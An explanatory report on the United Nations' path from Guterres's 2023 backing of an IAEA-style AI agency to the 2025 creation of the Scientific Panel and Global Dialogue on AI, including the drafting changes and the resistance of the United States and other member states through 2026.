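# The United Nations' path toward AI governance bodies and the resistance of member states

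## Why did the UN not propose an AI agency after Guterres backed one?

In August 2025 the member states of the United Nations (UN) created two artificial intelligence (AI) governance bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) consists of 40 experts who assess evidence but may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly meeting of governments and others, first held in Geneva in July 2026. Neither can inspect a company or bind a government. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had backed a stronger body, an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear sites around the world.

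A Secretary-General cannot create such an agency. The office runs the UN's staff, the Secretariat, and has no power to legislate. The Secretary-General can appoint advisers, publish proposals, bring people together and argue in public, but only governments can create new institutions. In the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, a majority can set up a body inside the UN by resolution, and the Secretariat must then service it. Resolutions on subjects such as AI do not bind the states themselves. The Assembly adopted its first two on AI in 2024, one in March on safe and trustworthy systems and one in July on capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power, data and institutions that AI requires. *Global Digital Compact* (2025), a brief from the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, calls them the first truly global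 efforts at the UN towards regulating AI. That description is generous, since neither resolution is legally binding.

For an inspectorate to work, states have to accept a duty to admit its inspectors, normally by ratifying a treaty. The General Assembly cannot impose that duty on a state that refuses it. The Security Council can issue binding orders on matters of peace and security, but China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto them.

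### What Guterres asked for in 2023

The best-known version of the idea came from industry. On 22 May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, wrote in the company's *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for AI systems far more capable than those of the time. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. The three thought that tracking computing power and energy use might make the scheme workable, and that companies could voluntarily adopt parts of it before any government acted. The agency would deal only with existential risk, leaving countries to decide what an AI may say. Models well below the threshold would need no licence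 or audit.

Three weeks later, on 12 June, Guterres gave a press conference about disinformation on digital platforms. When a reporter asked whether the UN should bring governments together on AI, he said he would be "favourable to the idea" of an AI agency "inspired by" the IAEA, according to the UN's transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. Reuters' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023) presented this as support for a proposal by some AI executives. Guterres credited no company and said that "several sectors" had already discussed the idea. OpenAI came up only when another reporter raised its proposal, and he then mentioned that the company's chief executive had recently met the UN's senior managers.

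When asked to expand on the idea of an AI agency, Guterres said that "only Member States can create it, not the Secretariat". He admired the IAEA as a "very solid, knowledge-based institution" with some regulatory functions, "even if limited". The authority OpenAI had proposed would have had much stronger powers, including auditing laboratories and holding back products. In the same press conference, Guterres said that AI was moving so fast that norms governments set today would probably be out of date tomorrow. He therefore expected to rely on codes of conduct and other "soft law", and to keep treaties for red lines such as a ban on weapons that kill without human control. His only firm plan for AI institutions was a board of advisers.

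On 18 July 2023, Guterres put the idea to governments at the Security Council's first debate on AI, which the United Kingdom had convened. According to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), he welcomed calls from "some Member States" for a new UN entity. He now named three models for it. The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research but does not carry out inspections. These models differed enough to leave the entity's form largely open, although Guterres did want it to "establish and administer internationally agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance".

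"We are opposed to establishing supranational oversight bodies for AI," Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, told the Council. He also questioned whether the Council was the right place to discuss AI and expected that a proper expert discussion of the risks would take years. China's Zhang Jun was more receptive, saying that many of the Secretary-General's proposals deserved study and supporting a "central coordinating role" for the UN. Zhang also wanted each country to be free to govern AI in a way that suited its own conditions, and recalled a Chinese offer to promote an international mechanism open to all. These remarks endorsed the UN as a venue but did not commit China to accepting inspections.

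The American representative talked about voluntary guidelines and a political declaration on military AI but did not mention the new entity. Neither did Britain, which was preparing its own summit, or France. Of the five states with a veto, one had objected outright and none had endorsed the proposal. Among the elected members, Brazil and Ghana wanted the wider UN membership to lead the discussion, and Ecuador asked for a legally binding framework. Mozambique wanted a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged.

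### What an inspector would count

The IAEA gets its powers from states, which agree to them in separate steps. States first agreed to the agency's Statute, a treaty that came into force in 1957 and gave it the tasks of spreading civilian nuclear technology and checking that nobody diverts it to weapons. Before the agency can inspect a member's nuclear sites, that state must also sign a safeguards agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges its members without nuclear weapons to accept an agreement that covers all their nuclear material. A Board of Governors of 35 member states approves these agreements and judges compliance.

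The state then declares what material it holds and where. Inspectors visit, take measurements, compare the accounts with what they find, and leave seals and cameras behind. The agency measures material against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed to make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. If the figures do not add up, or the state refuses access, the Director General informs the Board. The Board can find the state in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council, and only the Council can impose sanctions on behalf of all states. The Board reported Iran in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December.

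States put up with this partly because they get something for it. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, the expert group Guterres appointed in 2023, calls the exchange a "grand bargain" in which states get help with nuclear energy, medicine and agriculture in return for guarantees against weapons. It counts 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. The system has still had serious failures. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. Watson responded to OpenAI's proposal with *IAEA AI Model Has Already Failed*, a commentary for the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington.

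Hardware is the obvious thing to count for AI. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power, and chips, like uranium, are physical objects in a few places. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI found that developing countries host none of the hundred largest computing clusters that could train large models, though it calls the figure a proxy because many such clusters lack the right chips. A register of data centres is therefore conceivable, which is the best argument for OpenAI's comparison.

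Inspection becomes harder after training, because a finished model is a file. Guterres told the Council that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can travel the world "leaving very little trace", that powerful models were already in public hands, and that private companies led the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies. An inspector who had counted every chip would know where somebody could build a dangerous system, but not what the system could do or how many copies existed. Inspectors can measure plutonium in kilograms, but AI models have no equivalent quantity to measure. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the same meeting that there were no standards, or even best practices, for testing the most advanced systems for misuse and safety, which left governments with little basis for verifying compliance.

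The UN's advisers also contrasted AI with nuclear energy, which involves well-defined processes and particular materials, much of it under state control. "AI" is a loose term for something with very wide uses, and its strongest capabilities are spread across companies and governments. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, whereas the advisers expected weaponised AI to be cheap to build and easy to hide.

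A political difference may matter more than the technical ones. The nuclear bargain is strictest for countries that gave up the bomb, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept safeguards only voluntarily and on civilian sites. An AI agency of the kind OpenAI described would have to do most of its work in the United States and China, where the leading developers are, so it would need access that the IAEA has never had the right to demand from the strongest states. It is also unclear what the two countries would receive in return.

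### What the advisers concluded

Guterres convened the High-Level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023. It had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, and they served in a personal capacity. In his remarks at the launch, published by the United Nations as *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, he called the group "the starting point". Its co-chairs were Carme Artigas, who had run digital policy in the Spanish government, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. Members included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had briefed the Security Council in July.

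The group's terms of reference allowed it from the start to use its second report to recommend the "functions, form, and timelines for a new international agency". They also required members to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect fully the current UN structures and "national, regional, and industry prerogatives". It is hard to see how an inspectorate for AI companies could avoid affecting industry prerogatives.

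An interim report in December 2023 set out guiding principles and shifted the discussion from which existing agency to copy to which functions the world needed someone to perform. The members then held 18 themed sessions with more than 500 experts, received over 250 written submissions and briefed member states repeatedly. In a survey of 348 experts in May 2024, 74 per cent expected technical change in AI to speed up over the next 18 months.

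The final report found a "global governance deficit" and reported that 118 countries were party to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Its seven recommendations were a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network of training centres, a global fund, a framework for training data and a small AI office in the Secretariat. The report reflects a majority view, and no member had to endorse every point.

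The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wrote that the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far". Its consultations had also not revealed "much appetite on the part of Member States for an expensive new organization". Its members had considered what the UN could realistically achieve within a year, and an office of seconded staff met that test. The report does not name the reluctant governments or distinguish those who objected to the cost from those who objected to the powers, though Russia's speech in the Council shows that at least one government objected to the powers.

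The members did sketch the agency that they were declining to recommend. It might:

- develop and spread norms and standards for AI safety;
- monitor systems that could threaten international peace or cause grave breaches of human rights;
- receive and investigate reports of incidents and misuse;
- verify that states keep their international obligations;
- coordinate emergency responses and remedies for harm;
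- promote cooperation on peaceful uses.

Governments might reconsider if risks became "more serious, and more concentrated". The report suggests three possible thresholds: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain; the deployment of systems that investigators cannot trace back to a person, company or state; and any sign of "superintelligence", which the members did not see in the systems of 2024. Until then, they proposed monitoring the risks. The scientific panel could commission research on the question, and the policy dialogue could become a place to share information about AI incidents.

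The report warns that, because AI is fast, autonomous and opaque, waiting for a threat to appear "may mean that any response will come too late". Yet its thresholds mostly describe a threat that has already appeared. It doesn't specify how to measure any of them, and it leaves the decision to start a formal process to the member states, whose reluctance was one of the reasons for waiting. The report's own precedent also suggests that the process could be slow, since it traces the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 back to the Hague Conventions, the first of which dates from 1899.

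A defender of the advisers could answer that an agency without the big AI powers would have been worse than none, since it would have spent years and money inspecting countries with little to inspect. A shared scientific assessment might also persuade governments in the end. The report makes roughly this argument when it cites the IPCC as a model, saying that states need a common understanding of a problem before they will agree on a response. But they may not reach that understanding before the danger arrives.

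### What the Compact kept

The Advisory Body released its report on 19 September 2024, the date of its press release, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). Three days later, at a summit in New York, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact (the Compact) by consensus, meaning that no state asked for a vote (the date is from the timeline slides of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI). Diplomats had been negotiating the Compact for months, so it was not a considered reply to the final report. But they knew the advisers' thinking, and the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* refers to the proposed fund by name.

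| The Advisory Body recommended | The Compact provided |
|---|---|
| A scientific panel with yearly reports, quarterly digests and ad hoc reports on new risks | A commitment to establish the Panel, with "balanced geographic representation" |
| A policy dialogue twice a year | A commitment to start the Dialogue alongside existing UN meetings |
| An exchange that keeps a register of AI standards | A call on standards organisations to work together |
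| A network of UN-affiliated training centres | Encouragement for partnerships and use of existing channels |
| A global fund for AI | A request that the Secretary-General develop voluntary financing options |
| A global framework for AI training data | A working group on data governance in general |
| An AI office in the Secretariat | A request for a proposal on an office, building on the existing technology envoy's staff |
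| No agency for now, with thresholds for reconsidering | No mention of an agency or of thresholds |

The Compact made firm commitments only on the two proposals that required the least of governments, under which experts would write assessments and delegates would meet to talk. Where the advisers had wanted money or permanent staff, it contained only requests, invitations and plans for further study. It applies only to the "non-military domain", which excludes much of what Guterres had raised in the Security Council, including autonomous weapons. It also omits the idea of using the Dialogue to share reports of AI incidents.

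Even the Panel and the Dialogue existed only in outline. The Compact did not fix how many experts would sit on the Panel, who would choose them or how often the Dialogue would meet. It asked the President of the General Assembly to appoint two diplomats, one from a developed and one from a developing country, to lead negotiations on these details. The negotiations ended on 26 August 2025, when the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325. *Pacto Digital Global*, the United Nations' web page on the Compact, identifies the resolution as the founding text of both bodies.

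## What did governments create in 2025, and what did they remove on the way?

Resolution 79/325 has twelve paragraphs. The first three set up the Panel, the next five set up the Dialogue, and the last four deal with UN agencies, staff support, donations and renewal. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain chaired the negotiations and wrote the drafts as co-facilitators. They revised their first draft at least five times between March and August 2025.

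### What the Panel may do

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel's 40 members serve for three years "in their personal capacity", so they do not represent a government or an employer. They assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI by "synthesizing and analysing existing research". Their mandate does not include running experiments, and the resolution does not let them demand data from a company or test a model. The Panel may therefore have little to assess when a developer publishes little about a system.

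The Panel's main product is one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, a formula close to the IPCC's for its climate reports. The Panel could report that a safeguard fails under certain conditions, or compare how different laws have worked, but it could not tell governments which law to pass. It may also write thematic briefs when it considers them necessary, so urgent findings don't have to wait for the annual report. Up to twice a year, its co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, update the General Assembly and hear governments' views. The resolution does not require governments to approve the report. IPCC authors have less freedom because governments go through the summaries of their reports line by line.

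To fill the panel's seats, the Secretary-General publishes criteria, invites applications from anyone and recommends 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint. The list must balance geography, gender, disciplines and levels of technological development, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The Assembly first used this procedure in February 2026, when it appointed the members by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026).

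### What the Dialogue may do

The Dialogue meets once a year "for up to two days" alongside an existing UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. The programme consists of a plenary that includes companies, researchers and campaigners, a high-level segment for governments, a presentation of the Panel's report, and thematic discussions. The resolution lists seven subjects, including safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, open-source models, and the compatibility of countries' rules.

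Two co-chairs, again one from a developed and one from a developing country, pick the main topics and write a summary afterwards. For the first Dialogue, they were the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Global Partners Digital, a group that works on human rights in digital policy, notes in its guide *UN AI Governance* that the summary carries less political weight because governments do not negotiate it. A diplomat can quote the summary in a later negotiation, but any government can reply that it never agreed to the wording.

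The Dialogue makes no decisions. The UN's press summary of the adoption, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, described the Dialogue as a place for "consensus-building", but that term does not appear in the resolution. Under the resolution, participants are to discuss cooperation and share best practices.

### Who pays

The Secretary-General must support both bodies "within existing resources and mandates". Before the Assembly adopted the text, a Secretariat official read out a cost estimate, recorded in the automatic transcript of the meeting, United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025). Some of the new work would cost $12,800 in 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 in each later year. The estimate left out travel, which the Secretariat assumed donors would pay for, and much of the cost of the meetings, which nobody could calculate before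 knowing their format. The official added that carrying out the mandate would depend on the UN having enough cash, including voluntary contributions. Britain's delegate regretted that governments were adopting the text without knowing the full cost.

Paragraph 11 encourages states, foundations and the private sector to contribute, so AI companies can help fund a body that assesses the risks of their products. As a safeguard, the resolution requires contributions to be public, but it does not cap them or exclude any donor.

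### How the text changed

Earlier texts gave the Panel a more ambitious role than the final resolution does. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which the co-facilitators issued on 28 February 2025, summarized what governments had said so far. It described a panel that would scan the horizon, give "early warnings" about fast-moving technologies and start its own research on gaps in countries' capacity. The first full draft, which diplomats call the zero draft, still told the Panel to assess AI's "capabilities" and identify "model biases", as reproduced by the International Chamber of Commerce, or ICC (2025). None of these phrases is in the final resolution. Losing "capabilities" may matter little, because the Panel can hardly assess risks without asking what systems can do. Losing the early warnings matters more, although the thematic briefs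 could partly replace them.

The table covers the two main disputes, which were about how to choose and supervise the experts and what the Dialogue should lead to. Every version included a co-chairs' summary, so the last column lists only the outcomes each version would have produced besides the summary.

| Text (2025) | The Panel | Beyond the co-chairs' summary |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | A 20-member expert committee named by the Secretary-General and a 40-member advisory committee elected by the General Assembly | Nothing |
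| Rev1, 15 May | 40 members named by an appointment committee; reports twice a year to a standing Plenary on AI | A declaration for the General Assembly to adopt in New York years |
| Rev2, 4 June | 40 members proposed by the Secretary-General and appointed by the General Assembly; no committee or Plenary; annual report now "non-prescriptive" | A chapter on AI governance in the Compact's review |
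| Rev3, 24 June | Compulsory disclosure of interests; no UN employees; at most two members per nationality | A separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| Rev4, 17 July | At most two members per affiliation, with no limit by nationality; no mention of states' nominations | A negotiated declaration |
| Resolution, 26 August | At most two members per nationality or affiliation; "due consideration" for states' nominations | Consultations on "common understandings" |

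In the zero draft, the 20 experts would have run the Panel, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) by CADE, a civil-society project that followed the talks. The experts would have overseen all the Panel's reports, chosen the research topics and set up working groups, while the 40 elected advisers contributed.

The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that speaks jointly with China, wanted governments to have a larger role. In February it asked for a structure like the IPCC's, with government representatives sitting in a plenary and electing a bureau, and independent scientists in working groups below (Group of 77, 2025). It also wanted the Panel to be able to commission studies where research was missing, particularly on developing countries. In March it "strongly" rejected a selection committee, arguing that member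 states should elect the bureau themselves.

Rev1 included part of what the bloc wanted and came closer than any other draft to giving governments a standing institution for AI. Its Plenary on AI would have been a permanent body under the General Assembly, meeting twice a year to discuss and comment on the Panel's work. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) reports that the Plenary would also have elected half of the 20-member appointment committee, with the Secretary-General choosing the other half.

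Three weeks later, Rev2 dropped both the Plenary and the committee. In their covering letter, the co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), said that the draft drew on governments' edits and on "bridging proposals" for points where governments disagreed, but they did not say who had asked for which cut. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) called the draft "a clear regression" because it made appointments more dependent on states and gave outside groups a smaller part in the Dialogue. The same article reported that the Group of 77 and China could not support the draft because the bloc thought it did too little for developing countries.

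Dropping the Plenary deprived developing countries of a permanent forum in which their numbers would have counted, but it also freed the Panel's scientists from a standing body of governments that would have commented on their work twice a year and helped choose who appointed them. Whether this weakened the Panel depends on what one wants from it. Under the final rules, governments still appoint the members, but from a list drawn up by the Secretary-General. Rev2 called this a "closed list". The co-facilitators later dropped the word "closed", and the resolution leaves open whether the Assembly may replace individual names.

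### What made the Panel more independent

Several late changes strengthened the text. The UN published Rev2, Rev3 and Rev4 in full, all under the title *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025). Rev2 only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but Rev3 required them to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, both at nomination and throughout a member's term. Rev3 also barred UN employees from the Panel and required donations to be public. Rev4 added that the selection criteria must be published.

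The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but it does not make their declarations public, name anyone to check them or specify what happens to a member with a serious conflict. The Rev2 draft had listed "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts, but those words disappeared when disclosure became compulsory.

The limit of two members per nationality prevents the United States and China from dominating the Panel. In *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion* (2025), Rahimi-Midani, an environmental scientist who founded an AI company, objects that the limit may exclude first-rate candidates while powerful states continue to influence appointments quietly. Britain's delegate worried instead that governments would come to treat the two places as theirs, and told the Assembly that the rule created no "country slots" and gave no delegation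 a role in designating members.

### The military exclusion

Rev2 of the draft resolution only recalled the Global Digital Compact's limit to the "non-military domain". Rev3 stated that the resolution itself "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. Rev4 extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the final text kept that wording. The Panel therefore cannot use a broad reading of "risks" to address AI targeting systems.

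At the adoption, Russia's delegate stressed that the limit should apply strictly. He argued that military uses already had their own forums, chiefly the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

The exclusion of military AI is hard to apply to systems that have both civilian and military uses. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its network or help an army break into one. Global Partners Digital warned in June that the exclusion could leave out many such systems, including some with clear consequences for human rights. The resolution does not define where the civilian domain ends. The Panel could presumably assess what such a model can do and how criminals might misuse it, but could not discuss its use by armed forces.

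### The fate of paragraph 8

Paragraph 8 covers what the Dialogue should lead to. The Group of 77 and China had wanted policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks. Rev1 offered a declaration, which Rev2 reduced to a chapter in the Compact's review. Rev3 went further than any earlier draft. Under it, the President of the General Assembly would appoint two diplomats to lead consultations on "a Resolution on AI governance", which the Assembly was to adopt before the review. Rev3 also added more frequent reporting to the Assembly and a reference to building developing countries' capacity in high-performance computing. It came a week after Global Partners Digital reported that the bloc could not support Rev2. Rev3's changes look like concessions to the bloc, although the co-facilitators gave no public reasons for them.

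CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes the proposal for a resolution on AI governance as contentious. Although not binding, a resolution would have forced governments to bargain over each sentence, and diplomats tend to reuse wording that everyone has already accepted. Rev4, a United Nations draft, replaced the proposal with "intergovernmental negotiations" on a declaration reflecting common understandings on priority areas. The declaration would have been open to endorsement by "all relevant stakeholders", which would have allowed AI companies to sign it.

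On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández called Rev4 the "final draft" and placed it under a silence procedure, meaning it would count as agreed unless a delegation objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. The UN's public papers do not record whether any delegation did. But the files attached to the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Draft resolution* (2025) include a fifth revision with the date 1 August in its file name, and the text that the Assembly adopted differs from Rev4 on several points.

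The final version does not include a declaration or mention negotiations. Instead, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will "hold intergovernmental consultations to agree on ..." for AI governance. The result will be "an input" to the Compact's review and to further discussions. Governments are still supposed to agree on something, but the resolution does not specify what form it should take or what happens if they fail. The final version also omits the offer to let companies and other groups endorse the outcome.

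Governments that wanted more control also gained something after July. The final text restored "due consideration" for states' nominations, which Rev4 had left out. The last month of talks therefore seems to have involved a trade, in which the Dialogue's outcome was weakened and governments got a firmer role in choosing the experts.

Some positions became public on 26 August, when the General Assembly adopted the draft without a vote. Its President had submitted the draft, according to the library record of the United Nations' *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The American delegate objected even to the softened paragraph 8, saying that there was no need to agree on common understandings and that doing so would spoil the Dialogue as a place for "open and frank discussions". The United States therefore plausibly opposed the earlier versions, but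 this does not prove that it broke the silence in July. Argentina dissociated itself from the whole resolution, which recorded its disagreement without blocking consensus.

Iran's delegate, by contrast, regretted that the text had largely disregarded the Group of 77's priorities, including a plenary of governments, a negotiated outcome from the Dialogue every two years and fellowships for people from developing countries. The Group of 77 joined the consensus but warned that its flexibility did not mean it had given up its core priorities. The European Union was also "not entirely satisfied".

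### The review in 2027

The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, alongside the UN's forum on science, technology and innovation, though the resolution fixes only the year. Its co-chairs will then have little time for consultations before the General Assembly's eighty-second session opens in September. Governments will carry out the high-level review of the Compact during that session. Under paragraph 12, the Assembly "may" use the review to decide whether to continue both bodies' terms of reference.

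The resolution does not support some commentators' conclusion that the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more. Paragraph 5 convenes the Dialogue "annually" and gives no end date. Paragraph 6 names venues only for 2026 and 2027, but says that the Dialogue will "initially" meet there. Paragraph 12 allows but does not require the Assembly to take a decision, and it contains no expiry date. The terms of the Panel's first members also run until February 2029, well past the review. If governments did nothing in 2027, the yearly mandate would continue, and the alternation between the two cities would take the Dialogue back to Geneva in 2028.

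The commentators have a point that the two bodies are exposed. Nobody has fixed a host conference for any year after 2027, and the word "continuation" gives governments an opening to ask whether the bodies should continue at all. The Group of 77 and China saw this danger in March 2025, when they argued against a high-level review of either body. A majority in the General Assembly could renew both bodies over US objections. It could also narrow their terms, or revive the Plenary and the negotiated declaration that governments dropped in 2025.

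## Why do the United States and other governments resist a UN role?

The United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, 78/265 of March 2024. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, according to Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. That December, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a Security Council meeting on AI. In his speech there, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador James Kariuki thanked the United States for its leadership on AI governance. But the resolution spread principles that American diplomats had helped write and created no institution, and even then the United States had never endorsed an AI agency.

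The Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, did not immediately break with the UN's work on AI. In August 2025 its delegate criticised paragraph 8 of Resolution 79/325 but chose to let the text pass without a vote. The administration was evidently willing to oppose a resolution alone, because at the same meeting the United States demanded a vote on an unrelated resolution, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only country to vote against it, the United Nations reported.

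### From sponsor to opponent

The position hardened a month later. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that he also dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation". The Stimson Center, another think tank, noticed the change of tone from earlier American statements. In the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, the United States called UN efforts to control AI "counterproductive".

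The first vote against either of the new bodies came on 12 February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

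The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said she objected "with sovereignty in mind". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that she called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century. According to the Associated Press, she also complained that the experts had not been selected transparently, and she refused to hand authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

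The complaint about the mandate is hard to sustain because the body writes reports, and Article 13 of the UN Charter requires the General Assembly to initiate studies and make recommendations to promote cooperation, including in economic and social matters. The complaint about selection is stronger because governments voted on a finished list as a whole, though Guterres said that three UN bodies had first reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

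Ukraine abstained for a different reason. It supported the Panel and joined a European Union statement welcoming it, but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Ukraine's delegate said Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and saw a possible conflict of interest. Ukraine wanted a more independent Panel, while the United States did not think the UN should be doing this work. The UN's summary of the debate includes no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia. At the same meeting, the Assembly appointed an American to the Joint Inspection Unit, which audits the UN system, so the United States was not abandoning UN expert bodies altogether.

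Later American statements added an alternative to a UN role. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) says that AI governance "must be local" and that "real AI sovereignty" means owning and using the best technology for one's own people. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) connects this idea of sovereignty to a programme for exporting American AI. A country that takes part can keep sensitive data within its borders, but it will depend on American suppliers and on what the American government lets them sell.

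In June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, repeated the opposition to global frameworks but saw "potential benefits" in working with allies on certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). The United States attended the first Dialogue in Geneva in July, five months after calling it an overreach. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that it sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

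In a speech to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump called international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme" and compared people who fear AI to those who warned about global warming (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). The journalist Ashley Gold thought the speech left the administration almost alone, since even China's leader, Xi Jinping, had taken a different position (Gold, 2026, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) likewise describes China as open to international oversight within the UN. Isolation is a fair description of the February vote, but it fits less well with how other governments behave when the UN's role might grow.

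### How other governments limit the UN

On 19 June 2026 the Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, briefed the Assembly on their upcoming report. Nearly every speaker praised the Panel, and many also said what it should stay out of. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), a machine-generated transcript, runs to the end of the meeting and includes no American speaker, although any delegation could ask to speak.

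Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Arab Group, said each state had a sovereign right to set AI policy according to its own priorities. It wanted global governance to take account of each society's values and to rest on consensus, which would let any government hold up a decision. India asked the Panel to keep strictly to the mandate that governments had negotiated and to avoid prescribing policy. Russia insisted that the work stay non-military. Egypt wanted member states to keep the central role in decisions, and Iran wanted AI systems to respect national laws and sovereignty.

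These governments are defending different interests. India's request would protect the scientists from political bargaining and governments from unwelcome advice. The Arab Group's reference to national values could allow a state to reject a finding on human rights. Russia's condition keeps the Panel away from the weapons Russia is developing, though the United States and China also benefit. The speakers agree with the American government that states should decide but, unlike it, think the UN is a good place for states to talk.

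In late November 2026, the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters and includes all member states, voted on a resolution proposed by Russia. The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI for development and covered support for the Panel and the Dialogue. It passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), so fewer than half of the states taking part supported it.

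The American delegation said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that Russia was trying to influence another UN digital process before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue.

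Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented a General Assembly committee's adoption of Russia's AI resolution as a win for countries that want a digital future free from the dictates of a few states and corporations, Russian state media reported (Aleshin, 2026, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*). This position is consistent with Russia's 2023 statement to the Security Council that it opposed supranational oversight of AI, because a UN that only brings countries together cannot inspect Russia.

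Some of the draft's opponents wanted much more from international governance than its sponsor did. In September, about twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, had called for a global AI oversight body, according to *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026). The United States and China did not join them. A government can therefore vote against a UN text on AI because it wants less oversight or because it distrusts the sponsor.

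### Would a global authority concentrate power?

American officials attack "global governance" in general, but their arguments are strongest against an agency like the one OpenAI proposed in 2023, which could inspect laboratories and hold back products. Such an agency would know more about the most capable systems than most governments do, and it would decide who could build them. Whoever controlled its board would control that information and those decisions.

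Lovelace feared that authoritarian regimes would use international bodies to spread their "vision of controlled surveillance societies". Even a regime unable to build a leading model might get a vote on who may build one. The November result gives some support to this fear, since Russia won a majority over the objections of the United States, the European Union and Japan. If an agency gave each state one vote, a similar majority could overrule the countries where most of the AI laboratories are.

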